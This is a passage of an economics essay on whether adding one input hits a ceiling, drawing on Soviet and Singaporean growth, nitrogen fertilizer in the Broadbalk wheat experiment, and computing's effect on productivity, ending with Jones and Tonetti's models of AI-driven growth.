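*The Soviet Economic Decline* (Easterly and Fischer, 1995) reached the same conclusion as Weitzman a quarter of a century later, using data up to 1987. It estimated σ at 0.37 and productivity growth at about 1.1 percent a year in every decade from the 1950s to the 1980s. Easterly and Fischer noted that Japan and South Korea had also grown by raising capital much faster than output, but they thought the Soviet Union differed in its low σ, which made the diminishing returns unusually severe.

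### Low σ or falling productivity growth

The same slowdown is consistent with a σ near 1 if productivity growth collapsed. In growth accounting, the growth rate of output per worker equals productivity growth plus the growth rate of capital per worker multiplied by capital's weight. This weight is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by one percent. It stays constant if σ is 1 and shrinks as capital becomes abundant if σ is below 1.

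The statistics give the growth of output and capital, which leaves one equation with two unknowns, capital's weight and productivity growth. The following table shows the solution for each unknown when the other is fixed, using Ofer's figures and ignoring land. One column sets capital's weight at a third, and the other sets productivity growth at 1 percent a year.

| Period | Growth of output per worker | Growth of capital per worker | Productivity growth if capital's weight is always 1/3 | Capital's weight if productivity always grows 1% |
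|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1960 | 4.5 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 0.42 |
| 1960–1970 | 3.5 | 6.3 | 1.4 | 0.40 |
| 1970–1975 | 2.0 | 6.2 | −0.1 | 0.16 |
| 1975–1980 | 1.4 | 5.6 | −0.5 | 0.07 |
| 1980–1985 | 1.3 | 5.6 | −0.6 | 0.05 |

Both columns fit the record perfectly. A fall in capital's weight from 0.42 to 0.05 sounds drastic, but a σ of 0.4 implies a fall of about that size for the amount of capital the country added. (It would put more of the fall in the 1960s.)

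To choose between the columns, economists have to assume that σ is constant and that productivity follows some smooth path, then see which combination of the two best fits the timing. The timing is weak evidence because capital per worker rose steadily throughout the postwar period, so its effects are hard to separate from those of anything else that changed gradually. They would be much easier to separate if investment had stopped for a decade while technology advanced, but that never happened.

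In a market economy, income data would help estimate σ, because capital owners' share of national income should shrink if capital becomes abundant and σ is well below 1. But Soviet planners set wages and prices, so Soviet incomes are weak evidence of what labor and capital contributed.

The estimates are fragile. *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited* (Beare, 2008) found a simple error in Easterly and Fischer's equation. The equation allowed productivity to grow at a different rate in each decade, but it applied each new rate to the whole period since the start, so any change of rate made the level of technology jump (Saul, 2017, *Low elasticity of substitution or extensive growth?*). For example, if growth slowed to 1 percent after twenty years at 2 percent, the level of technology in the equation would immediately drop by nearly a fifth. Actual output had no such jumps, so the equation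 fitted best with almost equal rates in every decade. The steady productivity growth it estimated was therefore at least partly a result of the error.

Beare's corrected estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, was 0.75. Productivity growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1950s to 1.35 percent in the 1960s, 0.61 percent in the 1970s and −0.14 percent in the 1980s. The margins of error were much larger than before. According to Simon's *On the Soviet-American Macroeconomic Competition*, Beare concluded that technical progress had probably slowed but that almost nothing could be said about σ.

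In *Reply to Brendan Beare*, Easterly and Fischer (2008) accepted the criticism as "both valid and helpful". They let productivity growth change smoothly over time and still found a low σ. But according to Saul, their new estimate also shows productivity growth falling sharply, so it no longer supports their original claim that σ alone explains the slowdown.

Other attempts have not narrowed the range much. Nakamura (2015), in *Productivity versus elasticity*, estimated a σ of about 0.25 along with declining productivity growth, and thought it reasonable to attribute the Soviet slowdown to both. Bairam (1990), in *Capital-Labour Substitution and Slowdown in Soviet Economic Growth*, allowed σ to vary and found it below 1 and falling quickly. Replacing the CIA's series for output and labor with those of the Conference Board, a business research group, also raised Saul's estimate of σ from 0.37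 to 0.69.

Weitzman ran into the problem in a later paper, *Technology Transfer to the USSR* (1979), on whether imported Western machines were more productive than Soviet ones. The paper used figures for Soviet industry from 1960 to 1975, when capital nearly quadrupled and the workforce grew by half. A constant σ with steady productivity growth fitted these figures about as well as a σ of 1 with changing productivity growth. The estimate of σ for industry as a whole was 100, with a standard error of 5,770, so the figures ruled out almost no value of σ. The estimates for chemicals and petroleum were more precise and much lower, at 0.31 and 0.17.

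The evidence favors an elasticity of substitution (σ) below 1 and some fall in productivity growth, but this is not precise enough for a forecast. With equal weights on the two inputs, a σ of 0.25 implies that adding one of them can never raise output by more than about 26 percent, while a σ of 0.75 implies that output can rise to almost eight times its starting level.

### Misdirected investment

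Allen's own simulation matched Soviet history closely with a σ of 0.4, but he thinks the figure is an illusion, mainly because of Japan. Soviet output per head rose from $2,834 in 1950 to $7,078 in 1989 (in 1991 dollars), while Japan's rose from $1,873 to $17,757. Both countries had pushed investment to more than a third of output, and Japan ended up with almost twice as much capital per head. If machines were inherently such poor substitutes for workers, Japan's growth should have stalled sooner than the Soviet Union's. Estimates of σ for Japan and other rich market economies are 1 or higher.

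Estimates of σ usually assume that producers choose the cheapest combination of inputs, but Soviet planners did not, especially after the spare labor ran out. Allen describes two costly policy changes in the 1960s: planners shifted investment from building new factories to refitting old ones, and from mines and oil fields in the European part of the country to Siberia. Capital grew but output barely responded, so an economist who fitted a CES function to the data would find a low σ regardless of how easily the technology allowed capital to replace labor.

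Steel is an example of how Soviet investment was wasted. Japan built nine huge mills on open coastal sites. The Soviet Union took a similar approach in the 1960s and early 1970s, and productivity in its steel industry rose. Soviet planners then concentrated on refitting old, cramped plants, although Gosplan's own studies showed that adding capacity there cost 55 percent more than on a new site. Refitting did not save labor either. Plants in the Russian Republic that received such investment in the early 1970s increased their workforces by 18 percent. In iron and steel as a whole, capital rose by 55 percent between 1975 and 1985, while employment rose by 9 percent and output by 10 percent.

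Mining's problems were partly geological. Between 1977 and 1982, the rock that miners had to remove for each ton of usable iron ore rose from 5 tons to 8. Between 1975 and 1985, the coal industry's capital grew by 62 percent and its employment by a quarter, but its output rose by only 4 percent. The government could have imported raw materials, as Japan did, but it wanted to be self-sufficient. It could also have used less of them, but most farms, homes and factories had no energy meters.

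Allen also thinks the arms race reduced productivity growth. Military spending rose only from 12 to 16 percent of output between the late 1960s and early 1980s, but it took many of the best engineers and much of the research money away from civilian industry. If the arms race caused the whole fall in productivity growth, it had reduced economic growth by 2 percentage points a year by the early 1980s, more than half of the slowdown.

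The comparison with Japan is good evidence against a universal σ of 0.4, but weaker evidence that σ was high in the Soviet Union, because Soviet managers had reasons not to replace workers with machines. They earned bonuses for meeting output targets, and they hoarded workers in case the next target was higher. Changing a production line interrupted output, which put the bonus at risk. Chad Jones argues that σ rises over time as people invent methods suited to the new mix of inputs, but that requires somebody to benefit from inventing them. The Soviet Union had decades to adapt, and its factories were still short of workers in 1985.

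The misplaced investment also makes the case less relevant to whether scaling up one input hits a ceiling, because new machines in the wrong place add little output even if σ is high. However, the unfilled jobs and idle machines are direct evidence of a bottleneck, whichever production function is assumed.

### Singapore

Easterly and Fischer's results could suggest that other countries relying on capital accumulation for growth would stagnate too. Singapore seemed an obvious candidate because its investment rose from about 10 percent of output in 1960 to 47 percent in 1984, a larger share than the Soviet Union ever reached.

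Alwyn Young's *The Tyranny of Numbers* (1995) reports that between 1966 and 1990, Singapore's output grew by 8.7 percent a year, its capital by 11.5 percent, and its labor by 5.7 percent, counting better education as additional labor. That left growth of 0.2 percent a year in total factor productivity (TFP). Over the 24 years, capital grew by a factor of about 16, nearly the same as in the Soviet Union from 1950 to 1985. Output grew eightfold, almost twice the Soviet increase. But Singapore's labor also grew about fourfold, so its capital per unit of labor only quadrupled.

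Paul Krugman drew on an early version of this work in his 1994 essay *The Myth of Asia's Miracle*. He wrote that Singapore had grown "through a mobilization of resources that would have done Stalin proud." The employed share of the population had risen from 27 to 51 percent. More than half of the workers in 1966 had no formal education, and by 1990 two thirds had completed secondary school. Krugman argued that a country can make these gains only once. It cannot double the employed share again or invest 80 percent of its output, so he expected growth to slow, as it had in the Soviet Union.

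Young's figures imply that the return on each dollar of capital in Singapore fell by about half, because capital doubled relative to output while its owners kept receiving about half of national income. In *What Explains the Industrial Revolution in East Asia?* (2002), Chang-Tai Hsieh found that returns had stayed roughly constant while wages rose. He therefore estimated TFP growth from wages and returns, as Antràs and Voth did for Britain, and got a figure more than 2 percentage points a year higher than the estimate based on quantities of inputs and output. The two methods agreed for South Korea and Hong Kong.

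Hsieh suspected that the national accounts overstated investment. If so, Singapore had added less capital than previously thought and used it better. Interest rates and share prices are imperfect measures of the return on capital, especially where the government directs much of the saving, but Hsieh checked for financial controls, taxes and subsidies and found that they did not explain the gap. His result makes Singapore much less comparable to the Soviet Union. However, it still implies productivity growth of only a little over 2 percent a year, in a country that could adopt technology invented elsewhere.

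Singapore's income data also allow a test of σ that Soviet statistics do not. If σ had been 0.4, a fourfold rise in capital per unit of labor would have cut capital's share of income from about a half to a little over a tenth. The share stayed near a half throughout the period Young studied. Singapore's σ must therefore have been close to 1, unless technical progress favored capital by just enough to offset the effect of a lower σ.

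Singapore's growth slowed, as Krugman predicted, but did not stall. The economy grew by roughly 7 percent a year in the 1990s and 5 percent in the 2000s, compared with 2 percent in the Soviet Union in the early 1980s. Foreign companies built many of Singapore's factories, brought current technology, and had to sell the products at a profit. When wages rose, they automated or moved the work to a cheaper country, whereas Soviet plant managers in the same position could ask for more workers and credit.

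Trade also weakened the diminishing returns. A closed economy that keeps adding capital must use it to make more of what its own people need. A small trading country can move into products that need a lot of capital and little labor, sell them abroad, and import the rest. Singapore went from textiles and simple assembly to oil refining, chemicals and semiconductors. Jaume Ventura showed in *Growth and Interdependence* (1997) that a country in this position can accumulate capital for a long time without lowering the return on it, because world prices hardly respond to one small exporter. Lancashire had similarly benefited from being small when it imported its cotton from another continent.

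Singapore could also import workers, the scarce input. Foreigners made up about 3 percent of its workforce in 1970 and roughly a third by 2010. The Soviet Union, with well over 200 million people and a closed border, had no comparable source of workers once its surplus farm workers had left the farms.

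## Nitrogen fertilizer on a fixed area of farmland

The world's farmers cannot import land the way Singapore could import workers. Since 1961 they have increased their use of nitrogen fertilizer about ninefold, while the area under cereals has grown by only about an eighth. The cereal harvest per hectare has roughly tripled.

Plants need nitrogen to build proteins. Air is mostly nitrogen, but the nitrogen atoms are tightly bound in pairs that plants cannot split. Until the twentieth century, farmers relied on manure, on imported bird droppings from Peru and nitrate from Chile, and on clover and beans, whose roots house bacteria that can split the pairs. In 1909 the German chemist Fritz Haber showed how to make ammonia, a form of nitrogen that crops can use, from air and hydrogen. Carl Bosch turned the method into an industrial process at the chemical company BASF, which opened the first factory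 in 1913.

The Haber-Bosch process makes ammonia by the reaction N₂ + 3H₂ → 2NH₃. The reaction gives off heat, so low temperatures favor ammonia, but they also make the reaction far too slow. The process runs at 400 to 500°C over an iron catalyst, and at pressures of 150 atmospheres or more, which favor ammonia because two molecules take up less room than four. The hydrogen came from coal at first and later, more cheaply, from natural gas. In the 1960s, bigger factories with better compressors cut the cost again. The supply of nitrogen now depended on fuel and factories instead of land.

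These are approximate world figures from the UN Food and Agriculture Organization:

| | 1961 | 1980 | 2000 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen fertilizer (million tons) | 12 | 61 | 81 | 108 |
| Cereal area (million hectares) | 650 | 720 | 670 | 730 |
| Cereal yield (tons per hectare) | 1.4 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 4.2 |

Worldwide, nitrogen use rose fivefold between 1961 and 1980, while yields rose by about 60 percent. Between 1980 and 2022, nitrogen use less than doubled, but yields nearly doubled. Something else must have improved, but world totals don't show what.

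### The Broadbalk experiment

In the autumn of 1843, John Bennet Lawes, a fertilizer manufacturer, and the chemist Joseph Henry Gilbert sowed wheat on Broadbalk field at Rothamsted, north of London. Their successors have grown it on all or part of the field every year since. The field is divided into strips about 300 meters long, and from 1852 nearly every strip received the same treatment each year for more than a century. One strip has had no fertilizer or manure. Several get what Lawes called minerals (phosphorus, potassium, sodium and magnesium) with 0, 48, 96 or 144 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare. Rothamsted added a rate of 192 in 1968, and 240 and 288 in 1985. Poulton, Johnston and colleagues point out in *The Broadbalk Wheat Experiment, Rothamsted, UK* that Lawes and Gilbert did not randomize or repeat the treatments as modern researchers would. A small difference between two strips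 may therefore come from the soil, but most of the differences that matter here are large.

The table gives average grain yields in tons per hectare on strips that also received minerals. The figures for tall wheat come from *The Broadbalk Yields* (Garner and Dyke, 1969), those for 1970–78 from *The Broadbalk Wheat Experiment 1968-78* (Dyke, George and colleagues, 1983), and the rest from Poulton and colleagues.

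| Nitrogen (kg per hectare) | Tall wheat, 1852–1925 | Short wheat, no fungicides, 1970–78 | Short wheat, no summer fungicides, 1985–90 | Short wheat with fungicides, 1985–90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 1.88 | 1.49 | 1.47 |
| 48 | 1.57 | 3.56 | 3.71 | 4.05 |
| 96 | 2.21 | 4.86 | 5.29 | 5.90 |
| 144 | 2.52 | 5.51 | 6.26 | 6.77 |
| 192 | – | 5.49 | 6.05 | 7.26 |
| 240 | – | – | 5.93 | 7.60 |
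| 288 | – | – | 6.25 | 7.85 |

With tall wheat, the first and second 48 kilograms of nitrogen each added about 0.6 tons of grain, and the third added half as much. Lawes and Gilbert also tried 192 kilograms between 1852 and 1864. They found that nitrogen above 96 kilograms added only trivial amounts of grain, although the amount of straw kept increasing.

### Liebig's law of the minimum

The usual explanation for such a limit is the law of the minimum, which the German chemist Justus von Liebig made famous. Under this law, the nutrient in shortest supply relative to the crop's needs sets the yield, and adding more of any other nutrient does not increase it. In a production function, this means an elasticity of substitution (σ) of zero. If a ton of grain needs a kilograms of nitrogen and b kilograms of phosphorus, and N and P kilograms are available, the yield in tons is N/a or P/b, whichever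 is smaller.

In the Broadbalk wheat experiment at Rothamsted, the strip without any fertilizer averaged 0.84 tons per hectare between 1852 and 1925. Minerals alone added 0.14 tons, and 96 kilograms of nitrogen alone added 0.53. Together they added 1.37, about twice the sum of the separate gains. Nitrogen was evidently the scarcest nutrient, and the minerals mattered more once the crop had enough of it. According to *The importance of long‐term experiments in agriculture* (Johnston and Poulton, 2018), one of the two most important early results at Rothamsted was that crops did not respond to nitrogen where the soil held too little available phosphorus.

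Modern wheat shows the same dependence. From 2013 to 2018, wheat in its second year after a two-year break yielded 0.90 tons without fertilizer, 1.02 with minerals alone, 3.28 with 192 kilograms of nitrogen alone, and 7.16 with both.

The yield gains in the table shrink gradually, whereas Liebig's law implies that yields rise in a straight line and then abruptly stop rising. One likely reason is that the scarcest input varies from year to year and from one patch of soil to the next. Liebig also wrongly asserted in 1843 that crops could get enough nitrogen from the air. His long quarrel with Lawes and Gilbert over this may be one reason they kept the experiment going.

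Water can be the scarce input too. Dyke and colleagues found that well-fertilized wheat on one section did worst in 1975 and 1976, when the soil was driest. Unfertilized wheat varied less, presumably because a thin crop needs less water.

### Why tall wheat could not use more nitrogen

On the strips with 144 kilograms of nitrogen, the next limit was the shape of the plant. Nitrogen makes wheat grow more leaf and stem as well as more grain. By Garner and Dyke's figures, the tall wheat produced 64 kilograms of grain per 100 kilograms of straw without nitrogen, but only 48 at the highest rate. A long, soft stem with a heavy ear bends over easily in wind and rain, which farmers call lodging. Fallen wheat shades itself, rots, and is hard to harvest. The strip with the most nitrogen lodged often, so adding more would mainly have produced more straw that was likely to fall over.

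In 1968 Rothamsted replaced its tall variety, Squarehead's Master, with Cappelle Desprez, which had shorter straw and could produce more grain. Yields doubled on most strips that received nitrogen. The first 96 kilograms of nitrogen now added 3.0 tons of grain per hectare, compared with 1.2 tons for tall wheat, and yields leveled off at about 144 kilograms. Other changes also contributed to the increase. Rothamsted had introduced weedkillers a few years earlier and now applied all the nitrogen in spring, when the crop uses it better.

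A later trial isolated the effect of the variety. Between 1987 and 1990, Rothamsted grew Squarehead's Master next to Brimstone, a modern short wheat, on the same strips. At the best nitrogen rates, Brimstone yielded about 1.5 tons more grain per hectare where wheat had grown every year, and about 3.5 tons more after a two-year break. The total weight of grain and straw was the same for both varieties, so breeders had moved material from the straw to the grain rather than making the plant grow more. This also left less stem to fall over.

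Disease was the next obstacle. Rothamsted did not spray fungicides on the leaves in the 1970s, and powdery mildew was worst on the strips with the most nitrogen. After spraying began in 1979, the crop responded so well to nitrogen that researchers added the two highest rates. The last two columns of the table show that unsprayed wheat gained nothing beyond 144 kilograms of nitrogen, while sprayed wheat was still gaining at 288. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of the fungicides, because the sprayed wheat was also in its second year after a break and the unsprayed wheat was not. But the yields without nitrogen were almost identical, and Poulton and colleagues found generally that fungicides did little or nothing where nitrogen or phosphorus was short.

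Growing other crops between wheat crops helped for a similar reason, since it starves take-all, a fungus that rots wheat roots. For one variety grown from 1996 to 2012, the first wheat crop after two years of other crops could yield 2.6 tons more than continuous wheat, with 38 kilograms less nitrogen.

None of this did much for wheat without fertilizer. According to Rothamsted Research's *Mean long-term winter wheat grain yields 1852-2018*, the strip with no inputs has generally yielded around one ton per hectare, while the field's record is 13.8 tons, in 2014. *Establishing long-term nitrogen response of global cereals to assess sustainable fertilizer rates* reports that yields of the best-fertilized wheat in rotation rose fivefold over 150 years. Even the unfertilized strip received some nitrogen from polluted air, about 45 kilograms per hectare a year by the 1980s, up from 10 a century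 earlier. That may partly explain the higher starting point in the 1970s column.

An estimate of σ from the tall wheat alone would have implied a ceiling of about 2.5 tons. That was correct for that wheat in that field, but nitrogen eventually supported yields three times as high. This fits well with Chad Jones's argument that inputs become easier to substitute over time. However, nitrogen did not replace land by itself. Breeders and chemists removed one bottleneck after another, and each time, adding nitrogen raised yields again up to a new limit.

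### Dwarf wheat and the Green Revolution

In poor countries the change came later and faster. Norman Borlaug, who bred wheat in Mexico for the Rockefeller Foundation, had varieties that resisted rust, a fungal disease, but fell over when heavily fertilized. In the early 1950s he obtained seed descended from Norin 10, a Japanese dwarf wheat. Its dwarfing genes make the stem respond weakly to gibberellin, a growth hormone, so the plant stays short even when it gets plenty of nitrogen. Mexico released its first dwarf varieties in 1962. In 1966 the International Rice Research Institute, founded in the Philippines in 1960, released IR8, a short rice that also stayed upright when heavily fertilized.

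The new varieties needed water as well as nitrogen, since a dense crop dries out the soil quickly. Farmers in the Indian Punjab drilled wells, bought fertilizer and planted Mexican wheat at about the same time. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tons in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. Regions without irrigation mostly benefited later. *Two Blades of Grass* (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, 2021) describes the gains as massive and nearly immediate in the irrigated rice areas of Asia and the main wheat areas of Asia and Latin America, while other parts of the developing world at first benefited little.

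Breeders released high-yielding varieties of different crops at different times, so Gollin and colleagues measured the varieties' effect by comparing yields, in 90 developing countries, of crops that already had them with yields of crops that did not yet. The varieties raised food crop yields by 44 percent between 1965 and 2010, not counting the gains from moving land and labor to the improved crops. Wheat and rice gained most. A ten-year delay would have left income per person in these countries 17 percent lower in 2010.

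The comparison uses actual harvests, so the 44 percent presumably includes the effect of fertilizer that farmers applied only because the new plants could use it. The figure is therefore a better measure of what the redesign achieved than of what the genes did alone. For the crops that benefited most, annual yield growth rose by up to 1.3 percentage points. Over 45 years that compounds to about 80 percent, which is a large gain for people short of food but much slower than the rapid progress that AI forecasters discuss. In India, one crop came closer to that pace for a few years in the late 1960s.

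### Where the rest of the nitrogen goes

Much of the added nitrogen never reaches a crop. Nitrogen use efficiency is the nitrogen in the harvest divided by the nitrogen that farmers put on the field (Our World in Data, *Nitrogen use efficiency*, 2026). *50 year trends in nitrogen use efficiency of world cropping systems* (Lassaletta et al., 2014) reconstructed it for 124 countries, counting nitrogen from manure, nitrogen-fixing bacteria and deposits from the air as well as fertilizer. It found that more than half of the nitrogen added to cropland is lost to the environment, where it pollutes water and air. The usual estimate is that the share reaching the crop fell from about 68 percent in 1961 to about 47 percent around 2010. A more recent international estimate, described in Eos' *Index suggests that half of nitrogen applied to crops is lost*, is that efficiency has fallen by 22 percent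 since 1961.

These figures also show that the total nitrogen supplied to crops grew much less than the ninefold rise in fertilizer. The cereal harvest grew about 2.8-fold between 1961 and 2010. If other harvests grew by about the same factor, and the share of nitrogen inputs that ended up in the harvest fell from 68 to 47 percent, total nitrogen inputs grew roughly fourfold.

One would expect the share of fertilizer that crops recover to fall when fertilizer becomes cheap, because farmers will accept more waste if each kilogram costs little. But the fall is not inevitable. Dyke and colleagues found that short wheat recovered more of its fertilizer than tall wheat had, and Lassaletta and colleagues found that some countries had raised this share while others added nitrogen for little extra yield.

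### How long the redesign took

By 1864, Lawes and Gilbert had seen yields level off as they added more nitrogen, and by the 1870s Japanese farmers were growing short, heavily manured wheat. Few breeders elsewhere had a reason to connect the two facts while nitrogen was expensive. Once it was cheap, Borlaug needed about ten years to get from the first dwarf seed to a variety farmers could plant, and breeders spent the following decades extending the approach to other crops and climates. Factory owners were similarly slow to rearrange their buildings around electric motors.

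More effort did speed up the breeding. Gollin and colleagues report that India's whole rice program made no more than a few dozen crosses a year around 1960, while the institute in the Philippines averaged over 2,500 in its early years. But breeders had to grow every cross before they could judge it. Borlaug shortened the wait by planting in northern Mexico in winter and in the highlands near Mexico City in summer, which gave him two generations a year instead of one.

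## Computing power in the wider economy since the 1950s

The amount of computing that a dollar buys rose several billionfold between the 1950s and the early 2000s, the largest increase on record for any input. By comparison, fertilizer use rose about ninefold in sixty years.

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the economist William Nordhaus (2007) compared the speed of 253 devices, from adding machines to the personal computers of 2006. His unit is the speed of a person working by hand, who needs about seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers. He also calculated what each device cost to buy and run, adjusted for inflation. The table converts his typical costs into computing per dollar.

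| Period | Computing per dollar, relative to working by hand |
|---|---|
| 1900–1939 | 5 |
| 1940s | 18 |
| 1950s | 600 |
| 1960s | 14,000 |
| 1970s | 770,000 |
| 1980s | 10 million |
| 1990s | 22 billion |
| 2000–2006 | 3.3 trillion |

(The 1950s figure follows from Nordhaus's growth rates. The cost he prints for that decade is about a hundred times too high to fit them and looks like a misprint.)

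Machines had improved slowly before the Second World War. As late as 1946, a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in four contests out of five. Nordhaus dates the start of faster improvement to about 1944. His growth rates imply that computing per dollar doubled about every 22 months until 1980 and every 13 months after that. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) found that costs kept falling rapidly after his series ends and that the decline did not slow until the mid-2010s.

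*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) compares the growth of computing power with the growth of the whole economy. A desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but "we are not 100 million times more productive." American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, and the rate stayed the same after computers arrived. Growth of 2 percent a year multiplies income by 2.7 over fifty years.

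The contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because computers receive only 3 or 4 percent of national income. In a CES function where computing has a weight of 4 percent, a 100-millionfold increase in computing multiplies output by about 110 if σ is 1.25, by 2.1 if σ is 1, and by 1.2 if σ is 0.83. American history rules out the first result but does not clearly rule out the second, which would add 1.5 percentage points a year to growth and leave little to attribute to all other sources. Research labor has a much larger weight in AI research than computing has in the national economy, so a similar multiplication of researchers could increase research output much more at the same σ.

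### Solow's remark and the electric motor

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review*: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists came to call this the Solow paradox. *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett 1999) reviews one explanation, that computers made up only a small part of the economy and of its capital. But according to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, in Issues in Science and Technology, computers' share of real American investment in equipment rose from near zero in 1975 to more than 27 percent in 1996, while productivity growth stayed flat by historical standards.

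From about 1995 to 2004, American output per hour grew by around 3 percent a year, roughly twice the rate of the preceding two decades. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) cites studies that attribute to information technology nearly all of the late-1990s improvement in total factor productivity (TFP) and more than a third of all productivity growth since 1974. Some of the gain came from computer makers, whose products were improving very quickly, and some from firms that used computers to run their warehouses, shops and offices differently.

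Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, had offered a reason to expect such a delay in *Computer and Dynamo*, which compared the computer with the dynamo, the machine that generates electricity. New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but according to History News Network's retelling of David's account, an observer in 1900 would have found little sign that electricity was making business more efficient.

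The reason was the layout of the factories. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned long shafts under the ceilings, and belts carried the motion from the shafts to the machines. Owners stacked the machines on several floors to keep them close to the engine. At first they replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel but did not change the flow of work.

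The large gains came from giving each machine its own motor, an arrangement called unit drive. Owners could then remove the shafts, build lighter, single-floor factories, and place machines in the order of the work. Devine (1983) concluded in *From Shafts to Wires* that the energy savings mattered less than the greater output from the same capital and labor. But unit drive usually required a new building, and it did not pay to tear down an old one that still worked. David blames the delay on such "still serviceable manufacturing plants", in a passage quoted in Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. Electric motors passed the halfway mark in American factories only in the 1920s, some forty years after the first power stations. The economist John Kendrick estimated that manufacturing TFP grew by more than 5 percent a year in that decade, compared with less than 1 percent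 in the one before.

The comparison explains the wait before 1995 well, but it is less helpful in explaining the slowdown after 2004, when productivity growth fell back to roughly its earlier rate even though computing kept getting cheaper just as fast for another decade. Reorganizing a factory or a chain of shops raises output to a new level, and once most firms have done it, growth slows again unless they find something else to reorganize. Even the burst was well short of breakneck progress, since it lasted about nine years and at most doubled productivity growth.

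### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, explain the weak response of growth with a model in which production consists of many tasks. Within each task, a machine can fully replace a worker, and firms use whichever is cheaper. The tasks are complements, so output depends heavily on the ones that people or machines do worst, which they call weak links. In Jones's example, a computer can invert a matrix in an instant, but somebody has to decide which matrix to invert. In this model, σ measures how easily one task makes up for another, and they set it at 0.3. The elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is higher, because firms can also move tasks from workers to machines.

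Their simplest evidence is the share of income that goes to computers. It rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. This is the same test as for capital in Singapore. If σ is below 1, an input's share of income falls as the input becomes cheaper and more abundant.

Computers' share of income fell, which fits a σ below 1, but it fell surprisingly little. An official price index for computers and related equipment fell by about 18 percent a year between 1990 and 2004, which would cut prices about a hundredfold in 26 years. (Nordhaus's costs fell much faster, partly because a computer's case, screen and drives do not get cheaper as quickly as its processor.) With a σ of 0.3 and a fixed set of uses, a hundredfold fall in price would multiply the share by 100^(−0.7), or 0.04, and computers would now receive less than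 0.2 percent of income. The actual share of 3.0 percent implies either a σ of about 0.92 or a steady supply of new uses for computers.

Jones and Tonetti favor the second explanation. They estimate that machines get better at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do at theirs, and that most growth comes from moving tasks from people to machines. If firms had stopped moving tasks to machines in 1950, and machines had improved only at the tasks they already performed, at least 87 percent of TFP growth up to 2023 would not have happened.

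That figure depends on estimates from ChatGPT. Jones and Tonetti asked it to list the essential tasks in each industry and to estimate how far firms had automated each one in each decade. Its estimates put the automated share of tasks at about a third in 1950 and about four fifths in 2023. Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic". If automation actually went half as fast, their lower limit on the machines' advantage would drop from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the method could no longer show that automation mattered much.

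### What unlimited software would be worth

The model also gives an answer to what would happen if AI made some tasks free. Suppose a group of tasks receives a share s of national income. In the CES formula, output raised to the power ρ is a sum of terms, one for each group of tasks, and in a competitive economy each term's share of the sum equals that group's share of income. When a group's output becomes infinite, its term drops out, as labor's did in the calculation of the ceiling, and a fraction 1 − s of the sum remains. Output is therefore multiplied by (1 − s)^(1/ρ), which is the same as

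(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Software makes up about 2 percent of the American economy. At a σ of 0.5 the exponent is 1, so infinite software would raise output by a factor of 1/0.98, or 2 percent. This is why Jones said, in a May 2026 talk also called *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, that infinite software would make us "just 2% richer". At a σ of 0.3, the value he and Tonetti prefer, the gain is 0.9 percent. They repeat the calculation for all cognitive work, which they put at half of labor's income and hence a third of total income. The last row of the table shows the case where 95 percent of the economy becomes free.

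| Share of income going to the tasks that become free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times | no ceiling |
| 33% (cognitive work) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times | no ceiling |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times | no ceiling |

These figures are low partly because the calculation keeps the output of all other tasks fixed, so the people who used to do the automated work remain idle. If they moved to the remaining tasks and were as productive as the people already doing them, free cognitive work would raise output by about 79 percent at a σ of 0.3, instead of 19 percent. Many office workers would be less productive at first in jobs such as electrical work, so the actual increase is presumably between these two figures.

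The calculation also assumes that nobody finds new uses for free software. An economist who applied the same formula to computers in 1950 would have concluded that unlimited computing was worth almost nothing, because computers received almost none of the nation's income. That estimate would have been roughly right for payroll and ballistics tables, but far too low for the uses people found over the next seventy years. The 2 percent is a reasonable estimate of the effect of free software before firms have time to change how they work.

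### Scenarios for growth

To look further ahead, Jones and Tonetti assume that new ideas improve the machines. Better machines raise output, which funds more research and so produces more ideas. In one scenario, machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have in American business generally. Growth then rises slowly from 2 percent to 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would have been with steady 2 percent growth.

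The other scenario assumes that machines everywhere improve as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Mathematically, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always perform some essential task. By May, Jones had revised the growth path upward, to 13 percent by 2040.

The scenarios differ in an index of how strongly the loop reinforces itself. Growth explodes if the index is above 1 and settles at a constant rate if it is below 1. The index is 2.06 in the computer scenario and 0.95 in the cautious one. When the index is just below 1, small changes in it greatly alter the long-run growth rate. With population growing by 1 percent a year, an index of 0.95 implies that growth eventually settles at 19 percent a year, whereas 0.90 would imply 9 percent. The cautious scenario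 is cautious mainly because the economy takes so long to reach 19 percent growth.

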